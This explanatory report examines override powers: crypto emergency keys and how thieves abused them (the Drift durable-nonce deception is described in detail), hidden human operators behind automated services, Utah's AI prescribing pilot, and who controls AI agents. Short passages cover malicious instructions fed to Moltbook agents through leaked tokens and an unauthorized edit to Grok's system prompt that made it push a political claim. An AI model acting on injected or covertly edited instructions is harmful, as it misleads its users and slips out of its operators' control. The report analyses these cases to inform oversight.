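cost = S + Σ p × (T × D + B), summed over the possible threats.

S is the standing cost of having the override, even if nobody uses it. For each threat, p is the probability that it occurs and D is the money lost per minute until someone contains it. T is the number of minutes containment takes, and B is the disruption to everyone else.

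Take an invented program that faces a single threat with a probability of 5%. A thief would take US$1 million a minute, and stopping the thief would cause US$5 million of disruption. Key holders need 30 minutes and have a standing cost of US$4 million, because users dislike having to trust them. A committee needs 90 minutes and has a standing cost of US$1 million. In millions of dollars, the costs are:

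- Key holders: 4 + 0.05 × (30 × 1 + 5) = 5.75
- Committee: 1 + 0.05 × (90 × 1 + 5) = 5.75

The two designs tie. The committee's extra hour adds US$3 million in expected losses, exactly what it saves in standing cost. Small changes to the example break the tie:

| Change to the example | Key holders (US$ million) | Committee (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| Threat of 10% | 7.50 | 10.50 |
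| Threat of 2% | 4.70 | 2.90 |
| Program holds only US$60 million | 5.75 | 4.25 |
| Thief takes that US$60 million in one transaction | 7.25 | 4.25 |

The last two rows need a limit on losses, because the formula lets losses keep growing until containment, even after the program has no money left. With a limit, speed is a reason to choose the faster group only if that group can act before the money is gone.

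Having no override can also be the cheapest choice. If the program held US$100 million and the thief took all of it, the expected loss would be US$5 million, with no standing cost and no disruption, which is less than either design costs in the original example. On these numbers, an override would save money only if the program held more than US$115 million.

The formula also treats disruption as fixed, however long a pause lasts. Elem and Talmon argue that a three-hour pause affects no more people than a one-hour pause. But a borrower who can't repay a loan, or a developer who can't launch a program, is usually worse off the longer the pause lasts.

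### The cost nobody can measure

The standing cost is the hardest number to estimate. In the example, the key holders win if their standing cost is US$3.9 million and lose if it is US$4.1 million, and no project could estimate it that closely. Elem and Talmon accept that the standing cost and the disruption are better treated as aids to thinking than as observable quantities.

One proposed formula for the standing cost of an override power multiplies the project's market value by a discount rate for the loss of trust, then by one minus the community's average sentiment. Sentiment ranges from −1 (complete hostility) to +1 (complete support). For a project worth US$400 million with a 1% discount rate and neutral sentiment, the standing cost is US$4 million.

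Elem and Talmon ran 271 forum and Twitter posts through VADER, a program that scores the emotional tone of words. They report an average score of +0.028 and take it as a sign that communities tend to accept interventions. But that figure is the average of ten group scores, and one group had only three posts. If every post counts equally, the average is about +0.007, which is effectively neutral. Anger at a thief can also score the same as anger at the people who intervened, and the score excludes users who left without posting.

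Sentiment makes a fairly small difference to the standing cost in this example. The most favorable reaction to a specific intervention, +0.210 for StakeWise, would lower it to about US$3.2 million, and the least favorable, −0.201 for Aave, would raise it to US$4.8 million. A discount of 2% instead of 1% would double the cost, and Elem and Talmon have no data from which to estimate the discount. The sentiment scores show only that reactions differ, although Elem and Talmon describe them as validating their model. Testing the model would require checking whether projects lose value when users learn of an override, and whether they lose more where opinion is hostile.

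Members' pay is one part of the council's standing cost. In the Arbitrum Foundation's *Arbitrum Security Program*, a proposal from August 2026, each of the twelve members receives US$5,000 a month, or US$720,000 a year in total. That is much less than the roughly US$100 million in stolen assets that the council moved in 2026, although it still isn't settled who will get that money.

How projects handle their own overrides may be better evidence than forum posts. In November 2025, StakeWise, which issues tokens for staked ether, destroyed and reissued US$20.7 million of its stolen tokens. The rescue was one of the most successful on record, and users welcomed it. The team then started a vote to give up this power.

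## How override powers are abused and stolen

StakeWise's users had reason to support that vote. A team that can destroy and reissue stolen tokens can do the same to anyone's tokens, for its own benefit or because a thief has tricked it. In April 2026, thieves used the emergency powers of Drift, an exchange on the Solana network, to take about US$285 million from its customers.

### Insiders with a mint key

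An admin key lets a project's insiders carry out a rug pull very quickly. Suppose a developer creates a token and a pool where people can swap it for ether. Many such pools set prices by keeping the product of their two balances constant. If the pool holds 1 million tokens and 100 ether, the product is 100 million. The developer uses the admin key to mint 9 million new tokens and sells them all to the pool, which then holds 10 million. To keep the product at 100 million, the pool keeps only 10 ether, so the developer gets the other 90, ignoring fees, and the token's price falls by 99%.

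Other powers work as well. A developer who can block transfers, for instance, can stop buyers from selling while insiders cash out.

There seems to be no reliable current count of these thefts. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* leaves out internal theft that companies haven't disclosed. Insiders can also blame an outside hacker, which puts the loss in a different category. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* puts payments to fraud schemes at roughly US$35 billion in 2025, but that figure is far too broad to help here. Coin Metrics' older tally of suspicious admin-key uses may still come closest, though it includes conduct milder than theft. A full count of rug pulls would include cases that need no override, such as when a developer who owns most of a token's supply ruins the other holders by selling it.

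Disclosure gives buyers some protection against rug pulls. Those who can read the code can check whether anyone can mint more tokens, and whether an honest developer has permanently given up that power. But a developer who plans to steal won't advertise it, and many buyers of new tokens either don't check the code or know the risk and hope to sell in time.

### How Drift's council signed away its exchange

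Drift, which offered lending and leveraged trading, had more than US$400 million in deposits, according to *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026). A five-member security council controlled its settings through a multisig. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), a reconstruction from blockchain records and Drift's own timeline, explains that any two members could appoint a new administrator. The appointment took effect at once because there was no timelock.

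According to Unchained (2026), Drift later said the thieves had run a six-month intelligence operation in which they met its contributors in person. The thieves needed two council members to sign something without understanding it, and a feature of Solana made such a mistake unusually damaging.

A signed transaction on Solana normally expires within minutes if nobody submits it. With a "durable nonce", the signer replaces that time limit with a marker stored in a special account, and the signature stays valid until whoever controls the account changes the marker. This helps people who sign transactions on an offline computer. At Drift, it let the thieves trick a council member into signing in March and use the signature in April.

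By March 23, the thieves evidently had signatures from two members of Drift's council. On March 27, Drift moved the council to a new multisig because its membership had changed. The move invalidated those signatures, but the thieves had two approvals again by March 30. BlockSec suggests that the move may have helped them, since signers expect unfamiliar administrative requests during a changeover.

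They also created a token, CarbonVote, and traded it between their own accounts until it seemed to have a market price of about US$1. On April 1, Drift made a test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later, the thieves submitted two transactions that council members had signed in advance. The first proposed a new administrator and supplied one approval, and the second supplied the other and completed the change.

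Using administrator powers, the thieves made Drift accept CarbonVote as collateral, connected a price feed that overvalued it, and lifted the limits on withdrawals. They then borrowed real assets against the worthless token in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. Most of the money was gone sooner, and The Hacker News (2026) cites a PIF Research Labs analysis that found the main vaults were empty within ten seconds.

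Drift found no bug in its contracts and no evidence that anyone had stolen the signers' recovery phrases. *Drift Loses $285 Million* (WuBlockchain, 2026) reports that Charles Guillemet, the technology chief of Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, thought the thieves had probably gained control of signers' devices or keys. In either case, two valid signatures were enough for the contracts to carry out the thieves' instructions.

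### What might have saved Drift

Requiring a third signature would have made the deception harder, though perhaps not much harder for people who had six months to work on it. A 48-hour timelock would probably have helped more, because the change of administrator would have been public before it took effect, and the council could have canceled it if it had that power. TRM Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, blamed a council migration with no timelock for removing "the protocol's last line of defense".

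Somebody would also have had to notice the pending change of administrator. The first suspicious nonce accounts were on the public ledger for nine days before the theft, and apparently nobody raised the alarm. A pending change of administrator is much easier to recognize than an odd account, but the project might have missed that too.

Anyone could have looked up the council's threshold on the blockchain and seen that there was no delay, but this disclosure did not prevent the theft. Rekt's *Drift Protocol* reports that the security firm Neodyme reviewed the administrator's powers in a 2024 audit. Someone who reread the audit after the theft found that it had not classified those powers as a flaw of any severity. This is understandable because the powers worked as Drift intended, but depositors may have taken a clean audit to mean that their money was safe.

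A warning that two people could empty the exchange within minutes might have kept some depositors away, or embarrassed Drift into adding a delay. It would not have discouraged the thieves, who could already read the settings. Hayden Adams, the founder of Uniswap, argued that projects whose admin keys can drain all the funds should stop calling themselves DeFi. Adams has a commercial interest in saying so, but the label does lead people to expect a decentralized exchange, which Drift was not.

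Circle's override, the power to freeze USDC, might also have helped Drift's customers. The thieves moved some of the money in USDC, and WuBlockchain reports that critics accused Circle of reacting too slowly.

### Signers who can't see what they sign

Radiant Capital lost about US$50 million in October 2024 in much the same way. Its multisig required signatures from three of its eleven signers. Malware on the signers' computers displayed a routine transaction while their hardware wallets signed a different one, which gave the thieves control of the lending contracts. crypto.jobs' *Drift Attributes $280M Exploit to North Korean-Linked Social Engineering Campaign* (2026) reports that Drift and the security team SEAL 911 have "medium-high" confidence that the same North Korean group carried out both thefts.

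The thieves who robbed Bybit in 2025 also tampered with the interface its signers used, as TRM Labs notes. Telling the public more about the signers' powers would have done little in either case, because the signers were the ones who lacked information. Guillemet recommends hardware that shows clearly what a transaction will do before anyone approves it. This protects a signer whose computer displays false details about the transaction, but it is less help to one who reads the request correctly and believes a false story about why it is needed.

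### Multichain's borrowed servers

Multichain was a bridge that relied on multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a piece of a key and must cooperate to sign. Blockworks' *Multichain* compares it to a multisig. Both designs are meant to prevent any single person from moving the money.

On May 21, 2023, Chinese police took away Multichain's chief executive, known only as Zhaojun. The operators of the project's signing computers then told the team that their access no longer worked. In a July statement reposted by Binance, the team said these computers "were actually running under Zhaojun's personal cloud server account". Nobody else on the team could log in to that account. The team also said, in a passage quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, that Zhaojun had controlled all the operating funds and investors'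 money since the project began. According to The Block, the police had also taken Zhaojun's computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases.

The statement suits the rest of the team, since it puts the responsibility on someone who was in custody and couldn't reply. But it is also an embarrassing admission, and the team had been unable to repair the bridge while Zhaojun was missing, which supports it.

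In early July, more than US$130 million left Multichain without authorization. Blockworks reported that the team held Zhaojun and his sister responsible, but the passages from the other reports establish only who had access to the servers. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) reported that the sister was also in detention and might be holding US$220 million of the funds. An outside observer might be unable to tell whether the transfers were a rescue, an inside job or a theft by someone with the confiscated devices.

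If Multichain had disclosed that its bridge depended on one person's cloud account, many users would presumably have avoided it or insisted on moving the servers. They couldn't have found this out themselves, because a blockchain records that a valid signature arrived, and the signature is the same whether the pieces of the key are in ten countries or in one account. An outsider would have needed the cloud provider's records or an independent inspection. Zhaojun was best placed to reveal the arrangement but also had the most to lose from doing so.

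Dividing a key among many operators reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes a network that replaces its signing key every three days and divides it among 150 validators, 100 of whom must take part in each signature. A thief still signed a transaction with the key. Chainflip said it had worked out how the key was exposed and had prevented a repeat, but it did not publish its findings.

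### World Liberty and Justin Sun

World Liberty Financial is a crypto project linked to the family of US President Donald Trump. COIN360 reports that Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron network, alleges in a lawsuit that he invested US$45 million in its token, WLFI. Buyers could not sell at first, but holders later voted to unlock 20% of their tokens on September 1, 2025. DL News reports that Sun claims the company quietly upgraded the token's contract as that date approached and gave itself the power to block transfers.

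World Liberty then froze Sun's tokens within days of the unlocking. Fortune (2025) reports that Sun admitted transferring some tokens but said he had not bought or sold any, and so had not caused a fall in the price. He offered to buy another US$10 million of WLFI. World Liberty replied that it did not "seek to blacklist anyone" and that it had frozen tokens in 272 wallets. But Sun's complaint says the company had sorted addresses into at least 19 categories with different restrictions, and that his was the only address in the category with a total freeze.

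Sun sued World Liberty in April 2026. *Justin Sun sues World Liberty Financial over WLFI token freeze, governance exclusion* (The Block, 2026) reports that he says the company also stopped him from voting, and that the company disputes the whole lawsuit. *Crypto billionaire Justin Sun sues Trump family's World Liberty Financial, alleging fraud* (CBS News) reports that Sun values the frozen assets at up to US$1 billion, far more than the US$107 million in Elem and Talmon's data. The two figures may cover different tokens or use prices from different dates.

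World Liberty sued Sun for defamation in May. It accuses him of improper transfers, "straw purchases" on behalf of undisclosed buyers, and betting that the token would fall (Bloomberg Law, *Trump-Linked World Liberty Sues Justin Sun for Defamation*, 2026). The company also says Sun was fully aware of its right to freeze the tokens (Miller, *World Liberty Financial Files Defamation Lawsuit Against TRON Founder Justin Sun*, 2026). World Liberty wanted to move the whole case into private arbitration, but in August a federal judge in California let Sun pursue his personal claims in open court. The ruling, which Faridi calls a limited procedural success in *Tron Founder Justin Sun Secures Procedural Victory To Keep Personal Claims Public* (2026), did not settle who was right about the freeze.

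Even if every accusation against Sun is true, World Liberty had a stake in the dispute it was judging. It froze his tokens more than seven months before he sued, and he could not sell them in the meantime.

Sun and World Liberty disagree, among other things, about whether the company disclosed its power to freeze tokens. If Sun is right, he could not have learned about the freeze function from a list of the contract's functions when he invested, because it did not exist yet. He would have needed to know that the company could change the contract and so add powers later. A timelock on the upgrade would not have helped him much either, because holders couldn't sell their tokens before September. If World Liberty is right, Sun knew about the power and bought anyway, so disclosure did not prevent the dispute, though it should make it easier for a court to decide.

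### How much theft depends on privileged access

The Drift and Radiant thefts were attacks on what TRM Labs calls "infrastructure", a category that accounts for most stolen crypto by value. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) counts US$2.87 billion stolen in nearly 150 hacks in 2025. According to TodayOnChain, the firm attributed US$2.2 billion of that, or 76%, to infrastructure attacks. In the first half of 2026 the share was again about 76%, although these attacks made up only about 15% of incidents, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026).

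Other counts differ mainly in what they include. Unchained uses figures from the security firm Blockaid, and *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) uses figures from another security firm, CertiK. Traders Union, which reports only on private key theft, gives the lowest share.

| Source | Period | What the category covers | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | 2025 | Attacks on keys, wallets and access controls | 76% |
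| TRM Labs | First half of 2026 | Attacks on the systems, credentials and signing tools that control assets | 76% |
| Unchained (Blockaid) | First half of 2026 | Compromised credentials, keys, signing systems, bridge systems and backend systems | 74% |
| Rivas (CertiK) | November 2026 | Wallet compromises, with private keys counted separately | 77% |
| Traders Union | Second quarter of 2026 | Private key theft | 5.7% |

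The largest thefts in TRM Labs's category, from Drift and Kelp, don't fit its description of the category as "chiefly private-key and seed-phrase theft". They account for US$577 million of the roughly US$739 million in the category for the first half of 2026. At Drift the thieves deceived the signers, and at Kelp they got a verifier to accept a false message. A project that responded to the 76% figure by guarding its keys more carefully would still be exposed to both kinds of attack.

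A few huge thefts also determine the percentages. Without Bybit, the 2025 share would be about half, and without Drift and Kelp, the early 2026 share would be about 41%. Nearly half of the losses CertiK counted for November come from an attack on a French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, involving unauthorized transfers from the bank's own account. Leaving that attack out would lower the share from 77% to about 55%. The number of incidents is even less informative. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) compares three counts for the half-year that range from 87 to 212 incidents, with losses of roughly US$1 billion in all three.

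The infrastructure share for all of 2026 will depend on how analysts classify the Binance theft. In EconoTimes' *Binance Estimates $6.3 Billion Loss After Unauthorized Withdrawal Requests* (2026), the exchange says the attacker may have got in through an engineer's laptop and then sent unauthorized withdrawal requests. Binance found no sign that its private keys had been exposed. Adding the theft to TRM Labs' half-year figures would raise the infrastructure share to about 97% if it counts as an infrastructure attack, and lower it to about 10% if it doesn't.

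None of these categories measures stolen overrides specifically. A thief who gets into an exchange's wallet doesn't use an override, because the theft is the same kind of payment the exchange makes every day. The Drift theft did depend on an override, and by TRM Labs' count it accounts for about 29% of everything stolen in the first half of 2026. Stolen overrides account for at least that share, and perhaps more, because some of the smaller thefts probably involved admin keys too.

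## Human operators behind services sold as automatic

According to Multichain's team, one person's login controlled all of the many computers that customers thought were guarding their money. Customers of other automated services can be wrong about whether a machine is doing the job at all. A hidden person may be doing the work that the company credits to its machine, which gives customers and investors a false idea of what the technology can do. Or the machine may be real but need a person's help when it gets stuck, so outsiders may misjudge what the service costs to run and how safe it is when nobody answers. A hidden person may also overrule the machine, which misleads customers about who makes the decisions.

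Strictly, only overruling a machine's decision is an override, because someone who does all the work has no machine decision to change. In practice, one worker may fill all of these roles in a single shift.

### Nate's purchasing assistants

The shopping app Nate offered one-tap purchases from any online shop. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that its AI completed purchases "without human intervention" except in unusual cases, and raised more than US$40 million. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. Its announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines filled in the checkout pages by hand.

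Prosecutors say Saniger also hid this from most of Nate's employees by restricting access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate and calling the figure a trade secret. According to an indictment passage quoted by PhilSTAR Life, a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 left Nate with a backlog of purchases, and Saniger responded by having an employee set up a second call center in Romania. Fortune (2025) notes that The Information, a technology news outlet, had already reported on the human labor in 2022, three years before the charges.

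The charges concern the investors. Software can handle more orders at almost no extra cost, while a call center has to hire more workers. If each purchase took a worker five minutes, a million purchases a month would require about 520 full-time workers. Shoppers presumably got their sneakers whether a person or a program placed the order. Their smaller grievance is that they gave their addresses and billing details to what they thought was a program.

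### The reviewers behind Just Walk Out

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, cameras and sensors track what customers take, and software charges them after they leave. The Information reported in 2023 that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system in mid-2022. They labeled images and videos to train the software and double-checked some transactions. According to Retail Insight Network, the outlet also reported about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, compared with an internal target of 20 to 50. Amazon disputed the numbers.

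The story attracted little attention until April 2024, when a cruder version spread online, in which workers in India supposedly watched shoppers and rang up their purchases. Wayt, in The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, complained that other outlets had distorted his reporting. Shibu, for example, makes a subtle change by writing that 700 of every 1,000 sales went through human review. The original figure was 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, which could also mean that staff checked 350 sales twice each.

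Amazon (2024) called the reports untrue and said that its staff "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". This doesn't rule out checking recordings afterwards, and the post gave no figure for how often staff reviewed sales. Amazon had already acknowledged to The Information that staff validated some transactions, and according to Shibu, a spokesman said this happened in only a small minority of visits. That small share is hard to reconcile with 700 reviews per 1,000 sales unless the rate had fallen since 2022 or the two sides were counting different things.

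Amazon's software did much of the work, evidently unlike Nate's, and labeling data is a normal part of training AI. But a reviewer who corrects a receipt overrules the software and changes what the customer pays. A customer who disputes a charge would want to know whether a person has already reviewed it.

Retail Insight Network says Amazon dropped the system from its grocery stores because the labeling took too much labor. Amazon said people doing a big weekly shop preferred a cart that shows a running total. Other companies kept adopting the system, and the number of their locations using it grew from more than 140 in April 2024 to over 360 by the time Amazon announced it was closing its own Go and Fresh stores. The cost of reviewers therefore doesn't seem to have made the system impractical in small shops, though it may have in large ones.

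### Remote helpers for driverless cars

Robotaxi companies employ people who watch a car's camera feeds from an office and guide the car when its software has low confidence about how to proceed. In November 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, told CNBC that its cars started a remote-assistance session about every four to five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars received this help 2% to 4% of the time.

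In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote operators to seven companies. All seven refused to say how often their operators step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office. They were more open about where the operators work and what they can do. The table uses five of the replies, which Markey's office published together with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

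| Company | Where the operators are | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Answer the car's questions and suggest a path |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Advise the car, change its path, nudge it forward or back and, as a last resort, drive it |
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Give information and advice |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Suggest maneuvers, or approve ones the vehicle proposes outside its usual limits |
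| Zoox | United States | Assess the scene and suggest a path |

Tesla's operators have the clearest override. They can take control of a car that has almost stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says this happens only rarely, after everything else has failed, and avoids the wait for someone to come and move the car.

Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but its reply to Senator Markey also describes a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Nobody had used the tool outside training when Waymo replied. In other situations, the car sends a question to a human operator, and its software determines whether to follow the answer.

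Waymo (2026) reports about 70 operators on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per operator, too many for one person to drive at once, which supports the company's claim that the operators don't drive. The ratio reveals very little about how often they help. With 70 on duty around the clock, they could handle about 1.4 million half-minute sessions a week, while Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles. The operators could therefore be handling a session every three miles, which is more often than at Cruise, or they could be idle most of the day.

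Waymo gave Markey two reasons for withholding the rate. The first was that the number of requests means little because the cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't apply to Markey's question about how often human input changed a car's plan. The second was that the figures are trade secrets. Competitors probably could learn something from them. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are a sham, but Saniger allegedly gave Nate's staff the same reason, and outsiders can't tell when it is legitimate.

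The rate matters for safety as well as cost. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. Operators were available throughout those miles, so the figure describes the cars and the staff together. It may well be accurate, but a city can't use it to predict how the cars would do if the staff were overwhelmed. The companies say a vehicle that loses contact will pull over safely.

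The companies also say that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. Markey's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that relied on wrong information from an operator and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The incident shows that a vehicle can act on an operator's mistake, though not how often this happens.

Markey's complaint about operators abroad is weaker. The median delay in sending a message is 250 milliseconds for Waymo's overseas centers and 150 for its American ones. In his report, Markey cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. If an operator takes several seconds to answer, an extra tenth of a second hardly matters. A more reasonable question is whether operators who hold only a Philippine driver's license know American traffic rules, although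 Waymo says it trains them on local rules.

None of the companies had exactly hidden its operators. Waymo had published an explanation with videos in 2024, and Aurora says it has discussed remote assistance since 2019. Yet a Waymo executive's mention of the Philippine staff at a Senate hearing alarmed politicians in both parties. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, sent a letter asking for an investigation of "foreign-based" operators, under a heading that called them remote drivers (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Waymo says they are not remote drivers. People who learn that operators exist, but not what they can do, may overestimate their role. Markey also asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, and planned a bill with reporting requirements.

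### Moltbook's agents and their owners

Moltbook opened in early 2026 as a social network where AI agents, programs that act on their own for a user, could post and reply to each other. Admirers saw the conversations as a glimpse of what machines do when left alone. Within days, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents had only 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each. One person could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and people could post as agents by sending the site an ordinary web request.

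Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that the site "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". The evidence is good on ownership, but it doesn't establish how many of the posts people wrote, since someone with 88 agents may have let all of them write for themselves. Many registered agents may never have posted anything. An owner can also influence an agent without writing its posts, by telling it to start a religion or complain about humans, and a reader would see the result as the agent's own idea.

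The open database made it even harder to know who had written a post. It contained the access tokens for all the agents, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that anyone with a token could edit or delete an agent's posts and feed it malicious instructions. A surprising post might have come from the AI, its owner, a person posing as an AI, or a stranger who had taken over the account, and Moltbook had no way to check. Posts from that period are not reliable evidence of how agents behave without people, even if most of them were genuine. The companies that supply the underlying models also have powers over agents, and would have them even on a well-secured site.

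### Is a human fallback a fault?

Companies can reply that a human fallback is good engineering and that only hiding it is wrong. Human operators help Aurora's trucks with situations such as an unusual road closure, which a person may understand at once but a sensor can't interpret. Waymo describes its operators as an extra safeguard, used even when the cars could proceed without them. It would be unreasonable to prefer a car that never gets such help. Nate, too, could have been a legal business if it had told investors that people were doing the shopping, but it might not have raised the US$40 million it did.

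This seems right about whether to have a fallback, but being open about it is harder than the reply suggests. A company can disclose that it uses human helpers without saying how much the service depends on them. Publishing the rate of human help also has a drawback. If the press treats every request for help as proof that a car isn't really autonomous, companies will want fewer requests, and the easiest way to get that is to have the cars drive less cautiously. It is therefore safer to publish the rate alongside crash figures.

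A human fallback can work badly even when it is disclosed. The operators may be tired, badly trained, too few, or so used to agreeing with the machine that they no longer check it. Disclosure doesn't fix these problems, but it gives customers and regulators a reason to ask about them.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. Patients upload photos of their face, and the AI can choose only treatments that go on the skin. The company and the state announced in advance that physicians would supervise it and that the supervision would loosen in stages:

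1. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. Up to the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions after it has issued the prescriptions.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives this schedule. Nolla's chief medical advisor described it slightly differently in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, saying the second stage covers about the next 500 patients. Patients who don't improve see one of the company's clinicians.

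In the first stage, the physician has a full override and can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, a physician who disagrees can only correct a treatment that the patient may already be using. Physicians are also likely to find different errors in the two stages. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, and physicians recognize every mistake they see. The chance that at least one turns up is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, among the first 100 patients and about 92% among the first 500. For a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance is only about 39% after 500 patients. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which should help catch rare mistakes if the test cases resembled real patients.

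The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the safety plan binding, and all parties must sign any amendment. Nolla therefore can't drop a stage on its own, whereas Oasis's signers set their own delay to zero. Nolla also may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm the AI causes. It reports to the state every month on how many patients it has served and how they have done.

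An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI handles renewals of existing prescriptions, has produced the kind of number that the robotaxi companies withhold. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a similar plan, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Patients must also be told that they are dealing with an AI. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

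Physicians disagreed with about one in eleven recommended renewals, which is a good reason to keep having physicians review them for now. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so they may have been inclined to agree with the recommendations. The state has started an independent review.

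## Who can change or stop an AI agent today

Utah's contract with Nolla sets out when physicians can overrule the company's AI. Most AI agents come with no such document, and several companies that the customer may never deal with can overrule them. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through many steps, with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, requires that an agent be able to do most of a task without its user, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. A chatbot that only recommends a flour supplier fails the third requirement, while a program that orders the flour can meet it.

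### An agent that buys flour

In an invented example, a bakery's agent checks the stock every night, compares suppliers and places orders of up to US$500. The bakery is the deployer, because it runs the agent, and the manager who tells the agent what to buy is the user. A small software company makes the agent, pays a provider for access to a model and rents servers from a cloud host. The agent pays with a company card or from a crypto wallet. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

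| Who | What they can do | How fast | Would the manager notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Replace the model, add hidden instructions, filter requests, pass them to another model, suspend the account | Seconds for a filter, hours for a suspension, often months for a planned replacement | An outage, yes; a change in the agent's choices, probably not |
| Software maker | Change the agent's instructions and tools, install an update, cancel the service | Minutes | Only if there is a notice or something breaks |
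| Deployer | Set spending limits and approved suppliers, cancel passwords, switch the agent off | Minutes | Usually, in a small firm |
| Cloud host | Shut down the server and, in principle, read or alter what runs on it | Minutes | A shutdown, yes; tampering, no |
| Payment or wallet service | Decline or freeze a payment, sometimes reverse one | Seconds to decline, often weeks to reverse | Yes, once an order fails |
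| User | Give new instructions or cancel a task | At once, if watching | Yes |

Any one of these parties can stop the agent, so their power to stop it resembles a multisig with a threshold of one. Suppose each of the four outside companies has an independent 2% chance per year of cutting the bakery off by mistake. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%.

Reversing what the agent has done is harder. No AI company can recover money the agent has already paid to a supplier. A card company sometimes can. A crypto payment is usually final unless someone has an override like those Tether and Arbitrum's council used.

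Changes to an agent are the hardest to notice. If the agent starts choosing one supplier more often, the manager may assume it has found better prices. A new model version could cause this by accident, even if the instructions stay the same.

The provider can also affect the most agents. The software company can affect only its own customers, but Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore change or interrupt nearly all of those agents. This resembles the "beacon" contracts on Ethereum, where changing one stored address replaces the code of many programs.

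### Hidden instructions

A quick way to change a model's behavior is to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user writes. Nobody has to retrain the model, and one edit can affect every later conversation. Anyone who can edit the prompt therefore has much the same power as someone who holds an admin key.

In May 2025 someone used this power on Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on X. xAI dated the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, in a post included in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The company said in a statement reproduced by IT-Online that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated xAI's policies. Grok had been posting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa.

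The edit to Grok bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor its answers around the clock. xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change for another incident in February.

Outsiders have only xAI's word that the edit was unauthorized, an explanation less embarrassing for the company than a deliberate decision. Even by the company's account, its controls let someone change Grok's public behavior without approval. People noticed quickly because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations, but an instruction to favor one flour supplier would attract much less attention.

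Publishing the prompts makes later edits easier to find, but only if the published text is the one in use. Users can't check this the way they could check a contract's code on a blockchain.

### Passing a request to another model

A provider can also keep the same instructions but have a different model answer. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing this in ChatGPT for sensitive and emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system could switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 in the middle of a chat, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

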